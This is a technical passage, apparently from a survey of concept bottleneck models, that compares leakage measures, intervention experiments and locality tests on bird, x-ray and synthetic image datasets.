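Leakage measures try to express the extra information as one number. They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and the mutual information $I(a; y)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces it. Parisini and colleagues compare each score $\hat{c}_i$ with its own label $c_i$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

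This is the concepts-task leakage score. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much better the scores predict one another than the labels do. Makonnen and colleagues instead ask what all the scores together add to a complete list of labels:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c) .$$

In the four-species example, $H(y)$ is 2 bits. The label "red wing" provides 1 bit because it narrows the four species to two, and its score provides 2 bits because it identifies the species. So $\mathrm{CTL}$ is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$ for "red wing". It is 0 for "curved beak", whose score adds no information beyond its label. The leakage is 1 bit by Makonnen and colleagues' measure, because the scores identify which of the two species left by the labels is correct.

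Now suppose that every species has different labels: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the "red wing" score keeps its four values, its $\mathrm{CTL}$ is still 0.5. But $H(y \mid c)$ is now zero, so the leakage measured by Makonnen and colleagues is also zero, whatever the scores contain. The same happens with class-level labels on CUB, so their measure would be close to zero there even for a CBM that recognised every species from the background.

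Both measures can also count good attribute detection as leakage. Suppose that one of two equally common species always has red wings and the other never does, but the annotator is wrong 20% of the time. The label then supplies only 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to identify the species, whereas a perfect red-wing detector supplies the whole bit. Both measures give a leakage of 0.72, although the detector responds only to red wings. A positive value is therefore hard to interpret when the per-image labels are noisy.

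Leakage can lower a model's class accuracy when the true labels replace all its attribute scores. Parisini and colleagues tested whether their leakage scores track this loss, which they measured relative to a class predictor trained on the true labels. Two of their CBMs, trained on generated images of simple objects, predicted every attribute and every class correctly. With the true labels, one lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points, and both leakage scores were higher for the second model. Across CBMs trained on CUB, the loss had a correlation of 0.72 with $\mathrm{CTL}$, which therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the loss. The correlation was 0.44 for an older leakage measure. On photographs of skin lesions, the correlation with $\mathrm{CTL}$ was only 0.49.

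Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on generated data with a known amount of added leakage. The estimates usually rose and fell with the true amount, but they depended on the classifiers used to estimate the two entropies. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. This can happen when the classifier that receives both scores and labels predicts worse on new data than the one that receives only labels. Such errors could be large on CUB, which has few training photographs per species.

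Schoen and colleagues (2025) proposed another kind of measure, based on how much irrelevant attributes contribute to a prediction. Without human labels to compare with, researchers can still limit how many attributes a decision uses, as De Santis and colleagues did. This makes it harder to spread class information over hundreds of scores, but it can't prevent all leakage, since a single score identifies every species in the four-species example.

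### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Few attribute lists contain everything needed to identify the class. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out scales, a model restricted to the list may be unable to recognise reptiles. The missing information then has to reach the class predictor some other way, or the model will be too inaccurate to use.

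On this view, it matters where the model stores the extra information. In the four-species example, the attribute's score also contains the leaked information. If a person confirms that a bird of species B has red wings and replaces its score of 0.65 with 1, the class predictor predicts species A. If a separate unit had distinguished A from B, the correction would have left that information intact.

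Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the class, $C$ the attribute labels and $R$ the part of the model's internal values that stays unchanged when someone corrects the attributes. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that $R$ contains everything in the image that helps to predict the class and is missing from the labels. The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each attribute to sit in the part of the model that a correction changes.

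To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training error: the class error when the true labels replace all attribute scores. For the best possible class predictor, this error equals

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C) .$$

The model can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, so reducing the error increases the useful information in $R$. The derivation assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't prove that training produces localisation, but argues that networks tend to learn it because it is the simpler solution.

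The main experiment used CUB with only 22 attributes. An independent CBM classified the species correctly in 47.6% of images, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed units, trained with the new term, reached 73.3%. Both predicted the attributes about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%. The hybrid was also more accurate in simulations of people's corrections. Leakage therefore does not always make attribute predictions worse or corrections useless.

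Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid uses attributes much as the independent CBM does. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species. Two independent CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

This comparison doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from the attributes, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If each of the five attributes contributes 2 to a class score and each of the 500 unnamed units contributes 0.1, the unnamed units supply 50 of the total 60, even though none of their weights is among the largest.

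The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed units affect many predictions. A user can see the 22 attribute scores but not which predictions depend on the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't give a fuller one when the attribute list is incomplete. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid for its accuracy, but it doesn't mean the hybrid relies more on attributes.

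Benign leakage may include information about the background. If forest and water help to separate two species with the same attribute labels, sufficiency requires $R$ to contain that information. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them aside. They matter more in medicine. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from attributes of a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model's score for tumour grade may also encode clues about the spread. A separate channel would let a doctor correct the grade without erasing those clues, but the doctor still couldn't see why the model recommended the treatment. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suitable for an attribute-based model if no further attributes are available.

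Whether a model needs leakage on CUB depends on which labels it uses. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the 112 class-level attributes as complete, because no two species have the same list. In that case $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is zero, and benign leakage can add nothing. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete because the per-image labels correctly predict so few species. They accept that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the attributes.

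For a hybrid model, Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would measure how often the prediction depends on the unnamed units. The score could look worse than it should if those units merely duplicate what the attributes express. On a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to try to stop them from memorising the training images and to make the class predictor rely more on the attributes.

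## What happens when an attribute is corrected, changed or hidden?

Coverage and probes show which attributes correlate with a model's predictions. To find out whether an attribute affects a prediction, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds. They can overwrite the model's internal value for the attribute, alter the attribute in the photograph, or cover the part of the photograph where it appears. These tests can give different results for the same model. In the invented CBM that infers a red crown from green pixels, overwriting the score for "red crown" changes the predicted species, but repainting the crown in the photograph has no effect.

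### Correcting a CBM's attribute scores

Most interventions on CBMs simulate an expert who notices mistakes in the attribute scores. If the expert corrects the attributes in a set $S$, the class predictor $h$ receives

$$\tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } j \in S, \\ g_j(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the new prediction is $h(\tilde{c})$. Koh and colleagues took the true values $c_j$ from the dataset's labels. On knee x-rays, correcting just two of the ten attributes reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, so one doctor working with the model might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies with people could confirm this.

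The size of the benefit depends on how the model was trained. The independent CBM did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but best once all ten attributes had their true values, because its class predictor had been trained on true labels. With all ten corrected, the prediction is $h(c)$ and no longer depends on the x-ray. That final result therefore shows how well the labels determine the severity, but not how the model computes its scores.

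One joint model, trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, got slightly worse when the true attribute values replaced its scores. That setting gave far more weight to the severity than to the attributes during training. The joint model with $\lambda = 1$ improved with corrections. Leakage is a likely reason for the difference, because a correction erases any extra information in a score. The model with $\lambda = 0.01$ computes every prediction from its attribute scores but doesn't use them as measurements of the named attributes.

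Koh and colleagues also replaced the small neural network that predicted the class with a linear model. Correcting attributes then helped less, although the two versions were about equally accurate before any corrections. The researchers could not explain this, but a linear formula may be unable to express how the signs of arthritis combine into a grade.

Correcting the bird models is more complicated, because the class predictors of the sequential and joint models receive unbounded logits instead of probabilities. Koh and colleagues set the logit of a present attribute to the 95th percentile of its training values, and the logit of an absent attribute to the 5th. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the body part was visible. Except in the joint model, accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of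 attributes. They corrected the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

The percentiles may explain part of the joint model's failure. The rarest attributes belong to 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the model's logits put every photograph in the right order, the 95th percentile for such an attribute falls at the border between birds that have it and birds that don't, so correcting the attribute to present gives it only a borderline score. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model that passes on probabilities, which they could set directly. Corrections worked better in that model, but it made more mistakes without them.

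The bird corrections also used class-level labels. Kazhdan and colleagues could identify almost every bird's species from 32 of these labels, so an expert who supplies many of them has nearly identified the species. Koh and colleagues call their results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

### Editing a standard network through a probe

A standard network has no attribute scores to overwrite. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, edited its features instead. They first trained a probe $q$ to predict the attributes from the features $z$ at some layer. For each image, they then looked for new features $z'$ that agree with the corrected attributes $c'$ but stay close to the original:

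$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde{z}), c'\big) + d(z, \tilde{z}) .$$

The list $c'$ contains the true values of the corrected attributes and the probe's predictions for the rest. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two feature vectors, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement with $c'$. The network's remaining layers then compute a class from $z'$.

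A simple case shows what the edit can detect. Suppose that the network's last layer is linear and that a linear probe reads one attribute along the direction $v$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by $\delta$, and the resulting change in the score of class $y$, are

$$z' - z = \frac{\delta\, v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta s_y = \frac{\delta\, w_y^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} .$$

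With $v = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = 5$, the features move by $(0.6, 0.8)$. This raises the score of a class with weights $(2, 1)$ by 2 but doesn't change the score of a class with weights $(4, -3)$. The edit can therefore show that an attribute doesn't affect the class scores, even if a probe predicts it perfectly.

Editing an attribute cannot reveal whether its probe tracks something else. In the invented woodpecker classifier, changing "red crown" from present to absent would lower the share of green pixels and change the answer to "tern". Overwriting the CBM's score also changes the answer to "tern", yet neither model uses the crown.

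Laguna and colleagues measure the benefit of corrections as the average reduction in the class error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(\hat{y}, y) - L_Y(\hat{y}', y)\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction before the correction and $\hat{y}'$ the prediction after it. They call this intervenability. If a correction raises the probability of the right class from 0.5 to 0.8, the cross-entropy falls by $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. A low value doesn't prove that a model ignores attributes. A model that relies on them and already predicts them all correctly has nothing to gain.

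The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to respond better to the edits. They adjusted only the layers after the edited features, to keep class error low when a random half of the attributes are set to their true values.

| Images | Standard network, as trained | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | Corrections help | They help more than in the CBM |
| Birds (CUB) | Corrections help | They help considerably more |
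| Chest x-rays (two collections) | Corrections don't help | They help more than in the CBM |

The x-ray networks predicted whether a patient had any abnormal finding, and the attributes were 13 labels such as fracture and fluid in the lungs. On the main collection, linear probes on the standard network reached an average AUC of 74.3%, compared with 74.4% for the CBM's attribute scores. On a measure that gives more weight to rare findings, the CBM scored 22.4% and the standard network's probes 17.0%. The standard network's features contained a good deal of information about the attributes, yet correcting that information didn't improve the network's answers. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely very strongly on these attributes.

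An unsuitable edit could also explain the negative result. On the animal photographs, corrections helped the standard network when $d$ was the straight-line distance, but slightly reduced its AUC when $d$ compared only the directions of the feature vectors. Non-linear probes produced larger gains than linear ones. On generated data, a larger $\lambda$ pushed many feature vectors outside their usual range, and the later layers were not trained on such vectors.

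Fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged, so a probe reads the attributes exactly as well as before, but the same edits now improve the x-ray predictions. How much a network relies on an attribute can therefore vary independently of how well a probe can read it. However, this result describes the fine-tuned network rather than the original, because fine-tuning trains the later layers to respond to the attributes.

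On the bird images, the fine-tuned network was visibly less accurate than the original until someone corrected its attributes. Laguna and colleagues think this is because the attributes were weakly associated with the features the network had learned. In the bird and animal datasets, all images in a class also share the same attribute labels, so corrections can reveal the class, as they do for CBMs.

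In another experiment on generated data, the attribute list left out information needed for the answer. The standard network was more accurate than the CBM, and it remained so after fine-tuning, which also made corrections more effective. Corrections made a post-hoc CBM worse. A standard network trained to accept corrections may therefore be more useful than a CBM when the attribute list is incomplete.

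### Changing the background

In the TravelingBirds experiment, Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of the images themselves and tested both kinds of model. They gave each species its own type of background in training and reassigned the backgrounds for the test, so a bird always shown on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop in the test.

| Model | Wrong species, ordinary CUB | Wrong species, reassigned backgrounds | Wrong attribute labels, reassigned backgrounds |
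|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The standard network has the lowest error on ordinary photographs and the highest when the backgrounds no longer match those in training. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against several kinds of background in training, whereas a species appears against only one. They call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of attributes to give the same benefit. The result also depends on which property of the images changes.

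Even with the bottleneck, the background was useful, because the type of place identified the species in training and the species determined all 112 attribute labels. A CBM could in principle learn to predict "red wing" from any of ten particular places. Its attribute errors were about twice as frequent with the new backgrounds as on ordinary photographs, so the backgrounds affected the scores.

However, the CBMs' attribute scores probably depended on the birds as well as the place. If the models had only recognised the place and looked up the matching list of attributes, naming the wrong species in 48.2% of cases would have given an attribute error of $0.482 \times 0.19 \approx 9.2\%$. This assumes that the confused species shared 81% of their labels, as assumed earlier for similar birds. Species confused because of their backgrounds would probably share fewer, which would make the error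 even higher. The measured error was lower, at 6.9%.

The experiment doesn't show whether the bottleneck itself helps, because Koh and colleagues don't report a result on these images for the standard network that learned attributes as an extra task. If that network had performed equally well, the benefit would have come from the attribute labels.

### Swapping one attribute

Changing one attribute and leaving the rest of the bird as it was matches the causal definition of reliance more closely. *SUB* (2025) does this with 38,400 generated images of 33 species. A typical image shows a blue jay with a yellow crown. The image generator works on two pictures in parallel, one of the species to be altered and one of a species that naturally has the new attribute, and averages the parts where they are most similar. This changes the chosen part while keeping most of the bird intact.

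When an attribute was swapped, annotators recognised the new one in 94.0% of cases and correctly left out the old one in 96.8%. The best concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model (CEM), detected the new attribute in only 45.7%. The comparison covers the 17 swapped attributes that are also on the usual list of 112. On ordinary CUB photographs, the tested models predicted up to 96.7% of attribute labels correctly.

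*SUB* describes 45.7% as worse than random guessing, which would reach 50%. However, a model can do well on one half of the test by calling every attribute absent. It would never wrongly report the old attribute, but it would also never detect the new one. More generally, a model that ignores the image and answers "present" with probability $p$ detects the new attribute in a share $p$ of cases and correctly omits the old one in a share $1 - p$. The two scores add up to 100% for any $p$, so a high score on either one alone is weak evidence. CBMs that did well at leaving out the old attribute often did badly at detecting the new one.

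A model that recognises the species from the rest of the bird and predicts that species' usual attributes would score zero on both, since it would predict the usual crown and miss the yellow one. The low detection rates are consistent with some dependence of this kind, but they could also arise because the images are artificial. Testing the same models on generated birds with their normal attributes would help to separate the two causes.

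*SUB* tests models that output attributes, but standard networks don't output any. To compare the two, researchers would have to read the standard network's attributes with probes or count how often the predicted species changes.

For standard networks, an exact edit can give a clear result. When Goyal and colleagues flipped the colour of their coloured bars, the answers did not change, so colour had no effect. Cruder edits remove a whole kind of property from ordinary photographs. Converting them to greyscale removes colour, shuffling small squares disrupts the overall shape, and smoothing removes fine texture. If accuracy drops, either the network relied on that property or it performs poorly on unfamiliar images. These edits work on any classifier, but they are too coarse to distinguish the effect of a red wing from that of a red belly.

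### Hiding the part that shows the attribute

If a score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring something else does. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on a CEM and on their most restricted CBM, which uses 33-pixel patches. Both were trained with class-level labels. The table shows the average fall in the score of an attribute that is present. The second and third rows are derived from the differences they report.

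| Blurred region | Local CBM (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The part named by the attribute | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated body part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random region | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The two columns use different scales and differently cropped photographs, so values should only be compared within a column. The CEM's scores barely change under any blurring, but its predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases when the relevant part was blurred. This fits the earlier finding that the CEM's hidden vectors carry information that its visible scores don't. The results table gives no such rate for random regions, so some of these changes may be due to blurring in general.

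The local CBM's attribute scores depend on particular parts of the image, though often the wrong ones. Blurring an unrelated body part has about 65% of the effect of blurring the part named in the attribute. Blurring the named part lowers the score by 0.755 for attributes of the head, but by only 0.135 for attributes of other parts.

This model allows a second test because each score comes from one patch whose exact position is known. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They counted only attributes that were present and correctly predicted, and whose body part was visible.

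| Body region | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so even a randomly placed patch would sometimes count as correct. Compared with random placement, the model hardly locates tails and legs. The 80% for heads is less impressive than it looks, since a model that used the head for every attribute would locate all the head attributes correctly.

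Saralajew and colleagues conclude that models trained with class-level labels use the head to predict attributes of other parts. The head is very useful for identifying a species, and under these labels the species determines the wing colour. Small patches prevent the model from using the whole bird at once, but they don't determine which patch it uses. Per-image labels reduce the problem because they sometimes differ between two birds with the same head.

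Earlier deletion tests on other CBMs support the same conclusion. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), by Raman and colleagues, finds that ordinary CBMs generally fail to tie attributes to their regions, and that larger and more varied datasets reduce this problem. Saralajew and colleagues report that masking regions of the CUB photographs in that work changed the attribute accuracy of a CEM and a probabilistic CBM by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the region was relevant.

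Accuracy is a coarse measure for such a test, because a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the yes-or-no answer. With class-level labels, the "correct" answer also remains "present" after the wing disappears, so a model that infers attributes from the species loses no accuracy. The results therefore show that the yes-or-no predictions are insensitive to the wing's removal, but smaller changes in the scores could go unnoticed.

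Jeon and colleagues, who propose the *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), looked at the scores directly. Saralajew and colleagues report their finding that the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value after deletion of the attribute's region. If a score is an average over positions in the image,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{u,v} w_i^\top f(u,v),$$

where $P$ is the number of positions, this would mean that the deleted region supplied only 10–13% of it. In a real network the split is less clean, because the features at neighbouring positions also depend on the deleted pixels.

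### Why the labels matter

Birds are a difficult case because their parts nearly always appear together. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used generated images of three playing cards. Each attribute is a card, and the class is the hand in a simple form of poker. They traced each score back through the network to find how much of the positive evidence came from the correct card.

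When the cards appeared in many combinations, CBMs drew about 70–80% of the positive evidence for an attribute from the right card. That share was much lower for most attributes when each type of hand always contained the same three cards, although the CBMs still predicted 99.99% of attributes correctly. In those images, the two and the four of hearts appeared only in straight flushes, and always together, so the model could not learn from training which card went with which label. It did learn to locate the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands.

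Furby and colleagues also tested a standard network of the same design and found only about 30–40% of the positive evidence on the right card, close to the one third expected by chance. This comparison is weak because they had removed the attribute error from training, so nothing connected a particular unit with a particular card, and the units predicted the cards with only 50% accuracy. Probes would have been a fairer way to find where the standard network represents each card.

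Results on chest x-rays were less clear. CBMs trained with per-image labels used different regions for different attributes, while those trained with class-level labels used similar regions for all attributes. But even with per-image labels, on average less than 40% of the evidence for every attribute fell inside the areas radiologists had marked. These maps estimate where a score comes from without changing the image, so they are weaker evidence than a deletion test.

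### Building locality into the model

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the design of the CBM by adding a layer that maps where in the image the evidence for each attribute lies. The attribute scores depend partly on these maps, and a weighted sum of the maps shows the evidence for the class. An additional training penalty discourages the maps from placing evidence for many attributes at the same position.

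They compared their model with earlier CBMs on about 5,300 test photographs from ten everyday classes, in which annotators had outlined 18 attributes. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area. The last column is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline. All three map measures also depend on whether the model classified the image correctly.

| Model | Attribute accuracy | Overlap with outline | Highlighted area inside outline |
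|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM (ResNet50) | not given | 6.2% | 21.6% |
| CBM by Selvaraj and colleagues (2024) | 85.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 90.2% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

SL-CBM is more precise, but the older model by Selvaraj and colleagues overlaps slightly more with the outlines. The older model also scores higher on the third measure, a variant of overlap, by 25.8% to 24.4%. More than half of what SL-CBM highlights still lies outside the attribute. The comparison isn't quite even, because SL-CBM produces its own maps while the maps for the other models come from Grad-CAM. A poor map for one of those models can therefore result from Grad-CAM rather than from the model itself.

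When Zhang and colleagues replaced predicted bird attributes with their true values, SL-CBM became more accurate and the two other models became less accurate. They attribute the difference to SL-CBM's better locality. But SL-CBM also predicted the attributes more accurately to begin with, at 83.7% against 69.4% for the post-hoc CBM and 59.2% for Selvaraj and colleagues' model, and its training includes a strong penalty for attribute errors. A model whose attribute scores are closer to the labels might benefit from corrections even if those scores came from the wrong part of the bird.

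### Tests on both kinds of model

Only some of these experiments include a standard network, and not all of those give it an equal chance.

| Test | Standard network | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting attributes inside the model | Yes, through a probe | Yes |
| Reassigning backgrounds (TravelingBirds) | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing evidence on playing cards | Yes, but without probes | Yes |
| Changing the colour of bars | Yes | No |
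| Swapping one attribute of a bird (*SUB*) | No | Yes |
| Blurring body parts | No | CEM and local CBM only |
| Masking or deleting an attribute's region | No | CEM, probabilistic and label-free CBMs |

The blurring test doesn't include an ordinary CBM of the kind that Ramaswamy and colleagues explained with ELUDE. It could, because the test can be informative without attribute scores. Researchers could blur a wing, count how often the predicted species changes, and compare that with how often it changes when they blur a random region of the same size. This would work equally well on a standard network and a CBM.
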